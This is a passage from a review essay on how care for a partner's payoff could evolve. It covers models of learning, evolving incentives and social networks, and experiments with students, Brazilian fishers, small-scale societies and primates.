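These results show that at least one rule can displace selfish learning, but not that selection would produce this rule, since McAvoy and colleagues supplied it. They also set its tolerance for inequality separately for each game, mostly by choosing the value that earned the fair learner the most against a selfish one, though a single value for all games gave similar results. A fair learner has to judge whether changing its strategy would raise the total payoff or narrow the gap between the players' payoffs. It needs only the direction of each effect, but even that requires some knowledge of its partner's payoff. By contrast, Dridi and Akçay's learners with freely evolving rewards need to notice only what each player did.

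McAvoy and colleagues add a re-analysis of an experiment in which people seemed to learn with an eye to fairness as well as money.

### Selfish learners who do cooperate

Selfish learners can end up cooperating. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes a population of selfish learners in which each player's chance of cooperating depends on its partner's last move. Each player gradually changes its strategy to raise its payoff against the population as a whole. Differences in how fast individuals learn can determine whether the population ends in unconditional defection or in stable cooperation close to the best possible outcome. The case against selfish learning is therefore strongest when both members of a pair learn at the same speed, as in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations.

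Another difficulty is that partners can respond too slowly for a learner to connect the response with what it did. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* examines individuals of varying quality who invest in a joint project and learn from reward alone, preferring actions that bring more than they had come to expect. When their partners respond too slowly, these learners invest as if nobody responded to them. Selection still acts on the payoffs that the slow responses produce, so an inherited bias could make up for what individuals can't learn.

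Computer scientists have also evolved social rewards in artificial agents. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), neural networks learn to act in two simulated environments, Cleanup and Harvest, where short-term self-interest harms the group. A second network, which evolves over a longer timescale, turns information about the other agents, such as their rewards, into an extra reward for the learner. The evolved rewards made cooperation possible and differed between the two environments, much as the stable weight on a partner's payoff differs between the lake and the team. But the agents had perfect knowledge of each other's rewards, and agents in the same group shared one reward network. Because of this sharing, no selfish mutant could exploit its caring groupmates, so the experiment did not test the threat that Other-regard learners failed to withstand.

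## When payoffs and partners evolve too

In the lake, team and prisoner's dilemma examples, selection could change what individuals wanted or how they learned, but payoffs and who met whom were fixed. In nature, these can change too. Cleaner wrasses are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger client fish, but they prefer the clients' mucus, and eating it hurts the clients. Some clients chase a cleaner that has bitten them, and others go to a different cleaner next time. Both reactions reduce what a cleaner gains by cheating. Akçay, Roughgarden and colleagues (2013), in *Biological Institutions*, use cases like this to argue that biologists should ask why animals interact in a particular set-up as well as how they behave within it.

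### Paying a partner to cooperate

Akçay and Roughgarden (2011), in *The evolution of payoff matrices*, started from a population that plays a prisoner's dilemma and asked whether mutants that alter the payoffs could invade it. Within a lifetime, individuals adjust their behaviour to get more payoff. Across generations, selection acts on the gene that sets the payoffs, and each individual carries two copies of that gene. The individuals' preference for more payoff doesn't evolve, and they don't come to care about one another.

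A small example shows how an incentive can spread. In the prisoner's dilemma that Salahshour and Couzin simulated, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing. Suppose that two cooperators earn 3 each, and that a mutant gives its partner 1.5 whenever the partner cooperates. A resident paired with this mutant earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The mutant still defects and earns 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Residents earn only 1 from each other, so the mutant spreads, although its partner also gains.

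An incentive below 1 would have no effect, because the partner would still defect. The mutant would never have to provide it either, so the trait could drift upwards until the incentive was large enough to make the partner cooperate.

When two of these mutants meet, each rewards the other for cooperating. The table gives the payoff to the individual in each row, with the original payoff in brackets.

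| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (3) | 1.5 (0) |
| Defect | 3.5 (5) | 1 (1) |

Cooperating is now the best reply to a defector, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, so each player wants to do the opposite of its partner. Biologists call this the hawk–dove game, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. A pair typically settles with one partner cooperating and the other defecting, which gives them 2.5 each on average. Akçay and Roughgarden likewise find that the prisoner's dilemma changes into a game similar to hawk–dove. With an incentive above 2, cooperating would be best whatever the partner did.

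They also find that, for a large class of mutants and games, the old and new genes persist side by side. This can happen when the incentive is too generous. A mutant that pays 3.5 earns 1.5 from a resident, which is more than residents earn from each other. But the resident earns 3.5 from the mutant, which is more than the 3 that mutants earn from each other. Each type therefore does better than the other when it is rare, and the population settles at half of each. How long this mixture lasts depends on which other mutants arise. For example, a mutant that paid only 1.5 would earn 3.5 from both types and spread.

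These incentives work through the partner's self-interest. According to *Providing incentives to cooperate can turn swords into ploughshares* (2010), a press release on the study, the game becomes more cooperative when animals can recognise their payoffs and react to incentives. An individual that offers an incentive to cooperate changes its partner's payoff without changing either one's goal, whereas a caring monkey changes its own goal and influences its partner indirectly.

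### Incentives and the room for care

Care between unrelated partners depends largely on whether their actions are complements or substitutes, and simple evolving incentives don't change which they are. In the original game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 if its partner cooperates and by 1 if its partner defects. With the incentive of 1.5, cooperating lowers the payoff by 0.5 in the first case and raises it by 0.5 in the second. The incentive adds 1.5 in both cases, so the difference between them is still 1 and the actions are substitutes to the same degree.

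The same is true of Bester and Güth's game. If each partner pays the other a fixed amount per unit of effort, the stable weight on the partner's payoff is still k/(2 − k), provided the partner's effort still affects the payer's payoff. In the team, a reward of 1 per unit would raise the effort of selfish partners from 6.67 to 7.33 and their payoffs from 44.44 to 46.44, but the stable weight would remain 1/3. The reward would not spread easily, because whoever introduced it would also be paying for the 6.67 units the partner was already putting in. Incentives change the complementarity only if they add or destroy value in a way that depends on what both partners do, like the joint bonus in the food game.

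Incentives could still affect care by changing the number of equilibria. Defectors took over when Salahshour and Couzin simulated the original payoffs, but in their snowdrift games, which can have three equilibria, care could evolve if both partners chose at random. An incentive that turns the original game into a snowdrift game might therefore let care evolve where it had not before. This is a conjecture, because neither model lets incentives and preferences evolve together.

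Other models of evolving payoffs leave out preferences, so they don't directly show whether individuals would come to care about others' payoffs. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024), animals inherit both a strategy and a fighting ability, which determines how likely they are to win a fight and how much they lose if defeated. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* describes an evolving trait that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a hawk–dove game and then into a harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does.

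### Networks that cooperation undermines

In *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, Akçay (2018) models individuals who inherit how they form social ties. They have no preferences, and each is born a cooperator or a defector. At each step, a random individual dies and another reproduces to replace it. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. The newborn always forms a tie with its parent. It also forms a tie with each of its parent's associates with one probability (social inheritance) and with each other member of the group with another probability (random linking).

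A cooperator gives help worth B in total, split equally among its ties, and loses C however many ties it has. Defectors give nothing and lose nothing.

When the linking probabilities are fixed, cooperation persists only if random linking is rare. When it is rare, individuals mostly deal with their parent and their parent's associates, who tend to have the same trait, so cooperators help other cooperators. This is the kind of sorting that r measures. Increasing social inheritance makes little difference over most of its range, but very high levels harm cooperation because the network becomes so dense that everyone is connected to nearly everyone.

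The outcome changes when the linking probabilities evolve as well. In simulations of 100 individuals with B = 2 and C = 0.5, starting with almost no random linking, cooperation quickly became common. Random linking then increased, and cooperation collapsed. In a population of cooperators, almost any new tie brings help, so individuals who link at random do better. Their descendants mix the population until defectors can find cooperators to exploit.

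The extra ties don't raise the group's average payoff. If an individual forms a tie with a cooperator that already has four others, it gets a fifth of the cooperator's help, worth 0.4, but the other four partners' shares each fall from 0.5 to 0.4, a combined loss of 0.4. In a fully cooperative group where everyone has at least one tie, the average payoff is 1.5 whatever the network looks like. Individuals who add ties are therefore competing for shares of a fixed amount of help, which destroys the sorting that produced it.

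If ties are costly to keep up, this competition has a limit. With a cost of 0.4 per tie, the new tie in the example is no longer worth having. Akçay found that costs of this sort can keep random linking low and cooperation common, but with two complications:

- More valuable help can make cooperation rarer. If B rises to 3, the same tie brings 0.6 and becomes worth having again, so random linking increases. Cooperation therefore needs a higher cost per tie to survive.
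- The cure can be worse than the disease. Cooperators with four ties each at a cost of 0.4 would average 2 − 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, less than defectors earn in a group where ties are free. In some of the simulations, more cooperative populations did have lower average fitness.

Either of two further conditions avoids most of this loss. If cooperators get an extra benefit from each other, a smaller cost per tie is enough and average fitness rises, though individuals end up with very few ties. Alternatively, something outside the model may keep social inheritance high, such as young animals spending time around their parent's associates. Descendants then tend to inherit each random tie, so a family that links at random soon has many ties to maintain. Random linking therefore evolves to a lower level, and cooperation persists. High social inheritance helps cooperation here, although it harmed cooperation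 when random linking was fixed.

Costly ties don't prevent cooperation from collapsing when a cooperator gives each partner a fixed benefit at a fixed cost per partner, instead of dividing its help among them. If cooperating is worthwhile at all, a tie to a cooperator is worth more than it costs, so random linking keeps increasing.

Akçay and Amiyaal Ilany had earlier estimated from real animal networks that the probability of social inheritance was between 0.5 and 0.8 and that of random linking between 0 and 0.1. Cooperation can persist in the model at these values. But this agreement is weak evidence that the model's process explains the networks, since animals may have other reasons for making few random ties.

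Evolving payoffs can undermine cooperation in a similar way. Akçay cites a model by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which established cooperation raises the benefits of cooperating until the temptation to defect becomes overwhelming.

Earlier results suggest that losing the sorting on such a network would reduce the stable weight on a partner's payoff from (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ) to ρ, so partners who respond to each other would still care somewhat about each other's payoffs. But an individual with dozens of ties probably responds less to each partner, which would reduce ρ too.

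### When sorting itself evolves

Alger and Lehmann showed that a population can evolve towards a moral weight of r, assuming that individuals' actions barely affect how related neighbours are. Models in which sorting evolves drop this kind of assumption. Newton (2014) argues in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* that the tendency to meet one's own kind has both genetic and cultural causes and should itself be subject to selection. Behaviour is then unstable if it isn't a Nash equilibrium in terms of fitness, or if it leaves everybody worse off than they could be.

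The lake example shows why. With r = 1/4, Alger and Weibull's *Homo moralis* fishes 3.81 and earns 16.33. A selfish mutant that also meets its own kind a quarter of the time earns 16.27 and dies out. But a selfish mutant that also inherits a habit of mixing at random meets only restrained partners while it is rare. It fishes 4.05 against them, earns 16.38 and spreads. *Homo moralis* had resisted the first mutant because selfish mutants sometimes had to share the lake with each other.

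Mutants can also invade a population of selfish fishers who mix at random and earn 16 each. Mutants that fish the efficient amount, 3.33, earn 15.56 from a selfish partner and 16.67 from each other, so they spread if they meet their own kind more than 40 per cent of the time. The fishing game's only Nash equilibrium is inefficient, so no behaviour in that game passes both of Newton's tests. But in the stag hunt, a population in which everybody hunts stags passes both.

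How serious this is for *Homo moralis* depends on what causes the sorting. Graduates who usually go into business with former schoolmates can stop doing so, but children can't choose their siblings. Relatedness among neighbours is an intermediate case, because it depends on how far offspring move, which can evolve. Akçay reports a model by Charles Mullon, Laurent Keller and Laurent Lehmann in which selection can split a population into cooperators that tend to stay and non-cooperators that tend to leave. Individuals in the model inherit only their actions and their tendency to disperse, not preferences, but the non-cooperators, like the selfish fishers, gain by getting away from their own kind.

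Another reply is that residents may be able to influence whom they meet. If the restrained fishers share the lake only with each other, the selfish mutant never gets the 16.38. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* credits Newton with showing that Kantian preferences (a moral weight of 1) can prevail when the matching rule is parochial, favouring one's own group. This result is compatible with the instability if the two cases differ in who controls the match, as they do on the lake.

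*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, by Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu, goes further and lets preferences determine who is matched with whom. Individuals can leave their partners, and a set of matches is stable when no two people would both do better by pairing with each other. Partners can agree to take different roles and toss a coin to decide who takes which.

Individuals who simply maximise the pair's total payoff can fail here because they tolerate bad treatment. In the prisoner's dilemma where McAvoy and colleagues' fair learners took turns, a lone defector earns 9 while its partner loses 1. No other outcome has a higher total, so a total-maximiser will go on cooperating with a selfish defector. It loses 1 every time and has no wish to leave. Wang and Wu describe two types of preference that avoid this trap:

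- One puts efficient play first and its own payoff second. In the example, two such individuals would leave their exploiters, pair up and toss a coin for who defects, which gives them 4 each on average.
- The other is parochial. It gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own type, and with its own type it maximises the total payoff.

Only the parochial type keeps its advantage when partners cannot see each other's preferences. An exploited individual of the first type may stay where it is because a new partner could be worse. A parochial individual gets no satisfaction from other types, so by its own standards it risks nothing by trying again. As a result, people sort themselves by type without any outside rule.

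In the terms used earlier, the parochial type gives full weight to its partner's payoff if the partner is of its own type. With any other partner, it is indifferent to all outcomes, even its own payoff. The model also assumes that finding a new partner takes no time or effort, and it describes only the matches at which people stop searching, not how they reach them. If searching took time, as it did for Frank's cooperators, an exploited individual might do better to stay with its partner, and the parochial type would lose some of its advantage.

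## What experiments on people and animals show

Theorists have shown that many preferences could evolve, including a fixed weight on a partner's payoff and Wang and Wu's parochial concern for one's own type. To find out which ones people have, economists pay volunteers to play short games in which someone who cares about the other player would choose differently from someone who doesn't.

### Six motives in one game

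In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) had 96 students in Zürich play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Two cooperators earned 30 each, two defectors earned 10 each, and a lone defector earned 50 while its partner earned 5. The students played once, for money, with an anonymous partner. Before knowing which role they would have, they chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. They also estimated how other people would reply.

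Second movers' replies reveal the most about preferences, because second movers don't have to guess what the other player will do. Of the 96 students, 45 always defected, 36 copied the first mover, 9 always cooperated, and 6 did the opposite of the first mover.

A fixed weight α on the partner's payoff can't explain the behavior of the 36 conditional cooperators. Returning cooperation means giving up 20 to bring the partner 25 more, which is worthwhile only if α is at least 0.8. Helping a defector means giving up 5 to bring the partner 40 more, which is worthwhile if α is at least 0.125. Anyone who cares enough to return cooperation would therefore help defectors too, which conditional cooperators don't do.

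Miettinen and colleagues compared six preference functions, including this one. Inequity aversion is a dislike of earning less than the partner and an equal or weaker dislike of earning more. Conditional concern for welfare gives the partner's payoff more weight when the player is ahead than when the player is behind. Reciprocity is the same, except that the concern falls if the partner has defected. The other two are selfishness and *Homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what would happen if both players used the player's own strategy.

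For each function, the researchers calculated the share of students whose choices fitted it, given what each student expected of others. A flexible function will fit many choices by chance, so they subtracted the share of all possible answers that the function would fit. The table gives the results assuming that everyone with the same pattern of replies has the same weights.

| Preference function | Students it fits | Score after subtracting lucky fits |
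|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% | 0.16 |
| Fixed weight on partner's payoff | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequity aversion | 53% | 0.28 |
| Conditional concern for welfare | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 |
| *Homo moralis* | 70% | 0.33 |

Which model fits best depends on the method of comparison. *Homo moralis* has the best score here, but a standard statistical comparison puts conditional concern and reciprocity well ahead and *Homo moralis* fourth. A fixed weight fits poorly by either method. *Homo moralis* also needs a weight of at least 0.8 to explain the conditional cooperators. In the models, the stable weight equals relatedness, r, which is only one half for full siblings, so a weight of 0.8 seems implausible among strangers.

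Conditional concern for welfare follows the pattern that made care stable in the food game, where a monkey valued its partner's payoff more when it was doing better itself. Miettinen and colleagues didn't test the monkeys' multiplied objective, but we can apply it to the payoffs in their experiment. A player with β between about 0.29 and 0.43 would return cooperation and defect against defectors. The food game's stable value of 0.325 falls in this range, but I wouldn't read much into the match, because the range leaves out the 10 francs, worth about 33 units in the game, that every student received for turning up. If players add that to their payoffs, returning cooperation needs a β of at least 0.55 while helping a defector needs only 0.19, so no β produces conditional cooperation.

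First moves are harder to interpret as evidence of care, because a selfish player will cooperate if they expect the partner to reciprocate. Among the students who always defected as second movers, 29 per cent cooperated as first movers. Students also tended to expect others to behave as they did. Conditional cooperators thought that 67 per cent of people would return cooperation, while unconditional defectors thought 35 per cent would. The true figure was 47 per cent.

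### Several motives in one person

People may have more than one of these motives at once. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated three together from the choices of 136 people in Tilburg: a dislike of earning less than the partner, a dislike of earning more, and the Kantian concern of *Homo moralis*. Each person played both roles in six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with less.

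One trust game can distinguish Kantian concern from care about others' payoffs. The first player either keeps the money safe, so that both players earn 30, or invests it. The second player can then share, so that both earn R, or keep most of the money, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10. Suppose the first player is sure that the second would keep most of the money. R can't matter to a first player who cares only about actual payoffs, because nobody will receive it. It does matter to a Kantian who would share in the second player's place.

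With a Kantian weight of 1/4, such a person counts the real loss at 3/4 of its size. Investing loses 20 in the half of cases where they move first, so the loss counts as 7.5. If both players invested and shared, each would earn R instead of 30. This hypothetical gain counts at 1/4 of its size, which is 10 when R is 70 and 5 when R is 50, so the person invests only when R is 70.

Van Leeuwen and Alger based their main results on 112 of the participants, excluding 24 whose estimates were implausibly large. The table gives estimates for a single average person. The second column uses logarithms of the payoffs, which account for people's dislike of risk and fit the choices considerably better.

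| | Payoffs as they are | Logarithms of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of earning less than the partner | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Dislike of earning more than the partner | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Kantian weight | 0.10 | 0.20 |

By the estimates in the first column, the average person values a unit of a poorer partner's payoff at about 0.36 of a unit of their own, and a unit of a richer partner's at about −0.15. They are generous when ahead and spiteful when behind. But the estimated generosity depends on the assumption about risk. An equal split in an ultimatum game is both the kind offer and the safe one, and in the second column caution fully explains why people propose it.

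The Kantian weight is more robust. It stays between 0.09 and 0.15 when Van Leeuwen and Alger divide people into three types, and it hardly changes when they add reciprocity. Even the type that defects in most prisoner's dilemmas has it. The patch model from the earlier section predicts a weight of about this size if, say, people's ancestors lived in groups of ten adults and between 30 and 50 per cent of the young moved away. This is only a calculated example, and other group sizes and rates of movement would fit equally well.

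In the estimates with logarithms, about 41 per cent of people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. Their preferences combine self-interest, Kantian concern and rivalry, the same combination that Lehmann and colleagues derived for individuals who compete with their neighbours. Van Leeuwen and Alger point out that evolutionary theory allows for this kind of spite.

### Fishers on a lake and at sea

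These games show which preferences students have, but not whether those preferences suit the way people make their living. The sign rule predicts care between unrelated partners whose efforts are complements and spite where efforts are substitutes. In *Ode to the Sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014) found something close to both running examples, the team and the shared lake, in north-eastern Brazil.

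The lake fishers Gneezy and colleagues studied work alone in small boats. About 50 kilometres away, sea fishers work in crews of two to eight, because waves, currents and heavier fish require large nets that one person can't handle. A fisher's pulling is presumably worth more when the rest of the crew pulls too. The two groups earn about the same, and the researchers met nobody who had moved between the two places.

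They recruited 219 lake fishers and 102 sea fishers for a series of one-off, anonymous games, with stakes worth more than two days' income.

| | Lake | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Money entrusted to a partner | 29% | 40% |
| Money returned by a trusted partner | 33% | 44% |
| Offer in an ultimatum game | 28% | 40% |
| Contribution to a shared pot | 35% | 42% |
| Donation to an outside orphanage | 38% | 46% |
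| Chose to hunt the stag | 32% | 50% |

The sea fishers were more generous or more trusting in every row. They took about as much risk as the lake fishers in a separate investment game, so willingness to take risks doesn't explain the gap. Fehr and Leibbrandt had earlier found that fishers' choices in these games predict how cooperatively they behave at work.

The direction fits the sign rule, but the lake fishers are not spiteful. They put more than a third of their money into a pot shared with fellow fishers, where a selfish or spiteful person would put in nothing. Lake fishers also have families, neighbours and other dealings, so the weight they put on others' payoffs may be a compromise, like the positive weight that evolved when the lake and the team were equally common. They may also not be strong rivals. Nobody measured how much one boat's catch reduces another's, and a sharper test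 would need to.

The donations bear on whether people give every partner's payoff the same weight or have a separate weight for each partner. An orphanage can't respond to a gift, so concern tailored to crewmates would not extend to it, yet sea fishers gave it more. We would expect this if a general preference develops in one part of life and then guides behaviour in others, as Alger, and DiGiovanni and colleagues, suppose.

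### Inherited, learned or selected

In 2012 Gneezy and colleagues returned and ran the donation game with women who lived in the villages but did not fish. The 20 women from the lake gave 27 per cent and the 34 from the sea gave 24 per cent. The samples are small, but there's no sign of the gap found among the fishers. If caring fishers have caring children, and generations of crew work have favoured them, that gap should also appear in the fishers' relatives.

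The gap could also arise because people with different preferences chose different places. Only 4 per cent of the sea fishers had moved to their village after starting to fish, compared with 21.5 per cent at the lake, and leaving out the newcomers changed the results little. Over the next four years, about 22 per cent of the lake participants left their village or gave up fishing, and they had played much like those who stayed. So neither arrivals nor departures explain the gap. But there were only three sea villages and eight lake villages, so some other difference between them could still matter.

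The remaining possible explanation is experience. In *Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies*, Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) tested how willing 289 fishers from the same villages were to compete. Each fisher threw a tennis ball at a bucket ten times and could choose either a fixed rate per hit or three times that rate if they beat an unknown rival. Among the lake fishers, 46 per cent chose to compete, compared with 28 per cent of the sea fishers. New fishers in the two places differed little, and the gap became clear after about 17 years of work. Among those with at least 20 years' experience, 54 per cent of lake fishers and 21 per cent of sea fishers chose to compete.

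Competing in this game couldn't hurt anyone, so the game doesn't measure spite. The study also compared fishers of different ages at one time instead of following them through their careers. But it suggests that work changes people. *Where do social preferences come from?* (2015), a study of fishers who divide their catch within teams, found similar evidence for sharing. How teams shared at work matched how their members shared in the laboratory, and the match was closer for people who had worked under a sharing rule for longer.

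If preferences are learned in this way, the models may still apply, because their selection process can work through imitation as well as genes. People could copy successful colleagues, who on a boat may be the ones others want to help. The models also need preferences to change more slowly than behaviour, and 17 years is slow compared with the time two people take to adjust to each other. But none of the fishing studies showed that fishers copy successful colleagues. Fishers could instead absorb the local norm whether or not it benefits them, and then the theory would not explain where the norm came from.

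### Whale hunters and fourteen other societies

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, compared a much wider range of livelihoods. Twelve field researchers ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies on five continents, for stakes of a day or two's wages. Mean offers ranged from 26 per cent of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, compared with a typical mean of close to 44 per cent in industrial societies.

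The Lamalera hunt whales in large canoes with crews of a dozen or more, while Machiguenga families produce almost everything on their own. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gain from cooperating in production and by how much they rely on markets. Together, the two rankings accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. Sex, age and relative wealth accounted for almost none of the differences between individuals.

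The Lamalera result agrees with Alger's conjecture that whale hunting should favour concern for others, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, offers in an ultimatum game may reflect fear of refusal instead of concern. Fear can't fully explain them, though, because offers in nearly every group were higher than the ones that would have earned the most. Second, the ranking measures how much people gain from cooperation, while the sign rule depends on whether one person's effort makes another's more productive. Both are high in whale hunting, so the Lamalera result can't show which one explains the offers.

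Some groups don't fit a simple link between livelihood and generosity. The Hadza of Tanzania share meat extensively, yet those in small camps offered only 27 per cent on average and often refused low offers. Henrich and colleagues relate this to the fact that many Hadza hunters share reluctantly and for fear of gossip or ostracism. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers above 50 per cent, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in debt.

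Henrich and colleagues think that players ask which familiar situation the game resembles and then act as they would there. If so, the Lamalera offer of 58 per cent reflects how they divide a whale. They may follow the rule for dividing whales because they care about their crewmates, or because it is the rule. Hadza in large camps offered 40 per cent, far more than those in small camps, which suggests that offers depend on local circumstances as well as on anything inherited.

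### Are generous players confused?

Many experiments use a public goods game, in which contributing to a shared pot raises the group's total but lowers the contributor's own payoff. Students typically contribute an average of 40 to 60 per cent of the money they are given. Contributions often fall when the same people play repeatedly. The usual explanation is that many people cooperate only as long as others do. This assumes that players understand the game.

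The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West suggest that players may match others' contributions because they mistakenly think doing so will earn them more. They had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, and found that players still matched what the computers gave. Concern for a partner's welfare can't explain this. If the players are instead mistaken about the game, contributions decline over time because people learn how to earn more.

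Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations in a repeated game with 616 Swiss participants. Experimenters normally show players both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information, because a disappointed cooperator needs to see what groupmates contributed, while a confused learner needs to see their own earnings. They concluded that learning from one's own earnings matters more than conditional cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues' re-analysis found signs of fairness in how people learn, which is evidence against this conclusion.

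Wang and colleagues replied to the earlier work with computers in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They let people play only after answering questions about the incentives correctly, and reported that 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, objected that 74 per cent of participants in one of these experiments still gave the wrong answer to the question Burton-Chellew's group had used to measure understanding. Players also kept raising their contributions to match the computers'. The two sides evidently disagree about what understanding means, and passing a quiz seems to me a poor guarantee of it.

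*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, a study of single-decision games, found that people did not contribute more when contributions were worth more to the group. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people place a fixed weight on others' payoffs. Such a person gives when that weight times the benefit exceeds their own loss, so a larger benefit should lead more people to give. Confusion about the game would explain the result, and so would a habit of giving a customary share. Only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the game, though this relies on their own judgement.

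Confusion is a less likely explanation for behaviour in simpler games. A second mover in a prisoner's dilemma chooses between two pairs of payoffs and doesn't need to work out the other player's reasoning. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's games, 50 per cent of people returned cooperation when doing so meant giving up 5, but only 15 per cent did when it meant giving up 45, so they were responding to the payoffs. Confusion also can't easily explain why sea fishers gave more than lake fishers, since the same experimenters mostly explained the same games to both groups, one person at a time.

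### Animals offered a free gift

Researchers usually test animals with the prosocial choice test. An animal chooses between an option that feeds only itself and one that also feeds a partner in the next enclosure. Its own reward is the same either way, so a selfish animal is indifferent. Any positive weight on the partner's payoff should make it favour the shared option, and any spite should make it favour the other. Experimenters also have to run the test with no partner present, since an animal might choose the shared option just because it likes the sight of more food.

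Joan Silk and colleagues gave chimpanzees this choice in 2005. The animals chose the shared option no more often when a familiar, unrelated group member could benefit than when the other enclosure was empty. Keith Jensen and colleagues also found no concern for partners in chimpanzees a year later. By contrast, Judith Burkart and colleagues found in 2007 that marmosets pulled a tray that brought food to the next enclosure and nothing to themselves more often when another marmoset was there, even an unrelated one that could not return the favour.

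Dridi and Akçay list several later studies, mostly of primates, that suggest concern for partners. In one, by Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos, capuchin monkeys tended to choose the option that gave a partner better food. In another, Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found that rats chose a reward for both sides more often when their partner was a real rat than when it was a toy.

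Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the chimpanzee results. An animal that fails the test may be indifferent to its partner, or it may not realise that its choice affects the partner. In 2011 Victoria Horner and colleagues used a simpler procedure, in which chimpanzees handed over tokens of two colours, one of which earned food for both animals. The chimpanzees preferred the shared reward. Begging and pressure from the partner made them less generous, so harassment doesn't explain the preference. Because the result seems to depend on the method, the 2005 finding is weaker evidence about chimpanzees in general than about how they behave with that apparatus.

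Burkart and colleagues linked the marmosets' generosity to the way they raise young, with several group members helping the parents. That fits the general idea that care evolves where animals depend on each other. But two carers feeding the same young are substitutes, so the sign rule predicts that unrelated carers will evolve to care less about each other. Helpers are usually related, and larger groups may bring joint benefits, either of which could outweigh this effect. We can't tell whether marmosets support the theory without knowing how one helper's effort changes the value of another's.

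The test also covers only part of what the theory predicts. Since the chooser loses nothing by sharing, it makes the same choice whether it gives the partner's payoff a tiny weight or a large one. Because a partner in the next enclosure can't respond, the experiment can show whether an animal carries over concern from its ordinary dealings, but not whether that concern is as strong as the responses that sustain it in the models.

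### What would count against the theory

For unrelated partners, the central prediction is that the weight on the partner's payoff equals the response coefficient ρ. Researchers could refute it by measuring both numbers in several long-standing relationships and finding that they don't rise and fall together. Strong care between unrelated partners whose efforts are substitutes would also count against the sign rule, unless the partners were simply matching each other's behaviour. A single such case would be weak evidence, because the preference might be a compromise between several kinds of interaction. A better test is to compare populations whose livelihoods differ in a measured way.

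Some experiments come close to measuring ρ in people. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large samples in six OECD countries, asked each participant how much they would put into a shared pot for every possible average contribution by three others. The slope of the answers shows how much more a person would contribute for each one-unit rise in that average. This is a response to a partner, but the partner is hypothetical and anonymous, and the objection about matching computers applies to this method in particular.

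The replies in the prisoner's dilemmas give another estimate. In Miettinen and colleagues' experiment, 47 per cent of students cooperated after their partner cooperated and 16 per cent after their partner defected. A first mover who cooperated therefore raised the partner's chance of cooperating by 31 percentage points. That was just enough to make cooperating more profitable, since against these replies a first mover would earn 16.7 on average by cooperating and 16.3 by defecting. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's six dilemmas, the increase ranged from 5 points, in a game where the actions were strong substitutes, to 46 points, in one where they were complements.

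These figures describe how strangers respond to each other once. To measure ρ, an experimenter has to change one partner's effort, hold it there and see where the other's effort settles. Biologists do this with birds by handicapping one parent, for example by fixing small weights to its tail, and counting how often its mate then feeds the chicks. The mate often makes up part of the shortfall, so ρ is negative, as the sign rule assumes for parents who share a brood. These experiments don't measure the other side of the equation, which is how much each parent values its mate's payoff.
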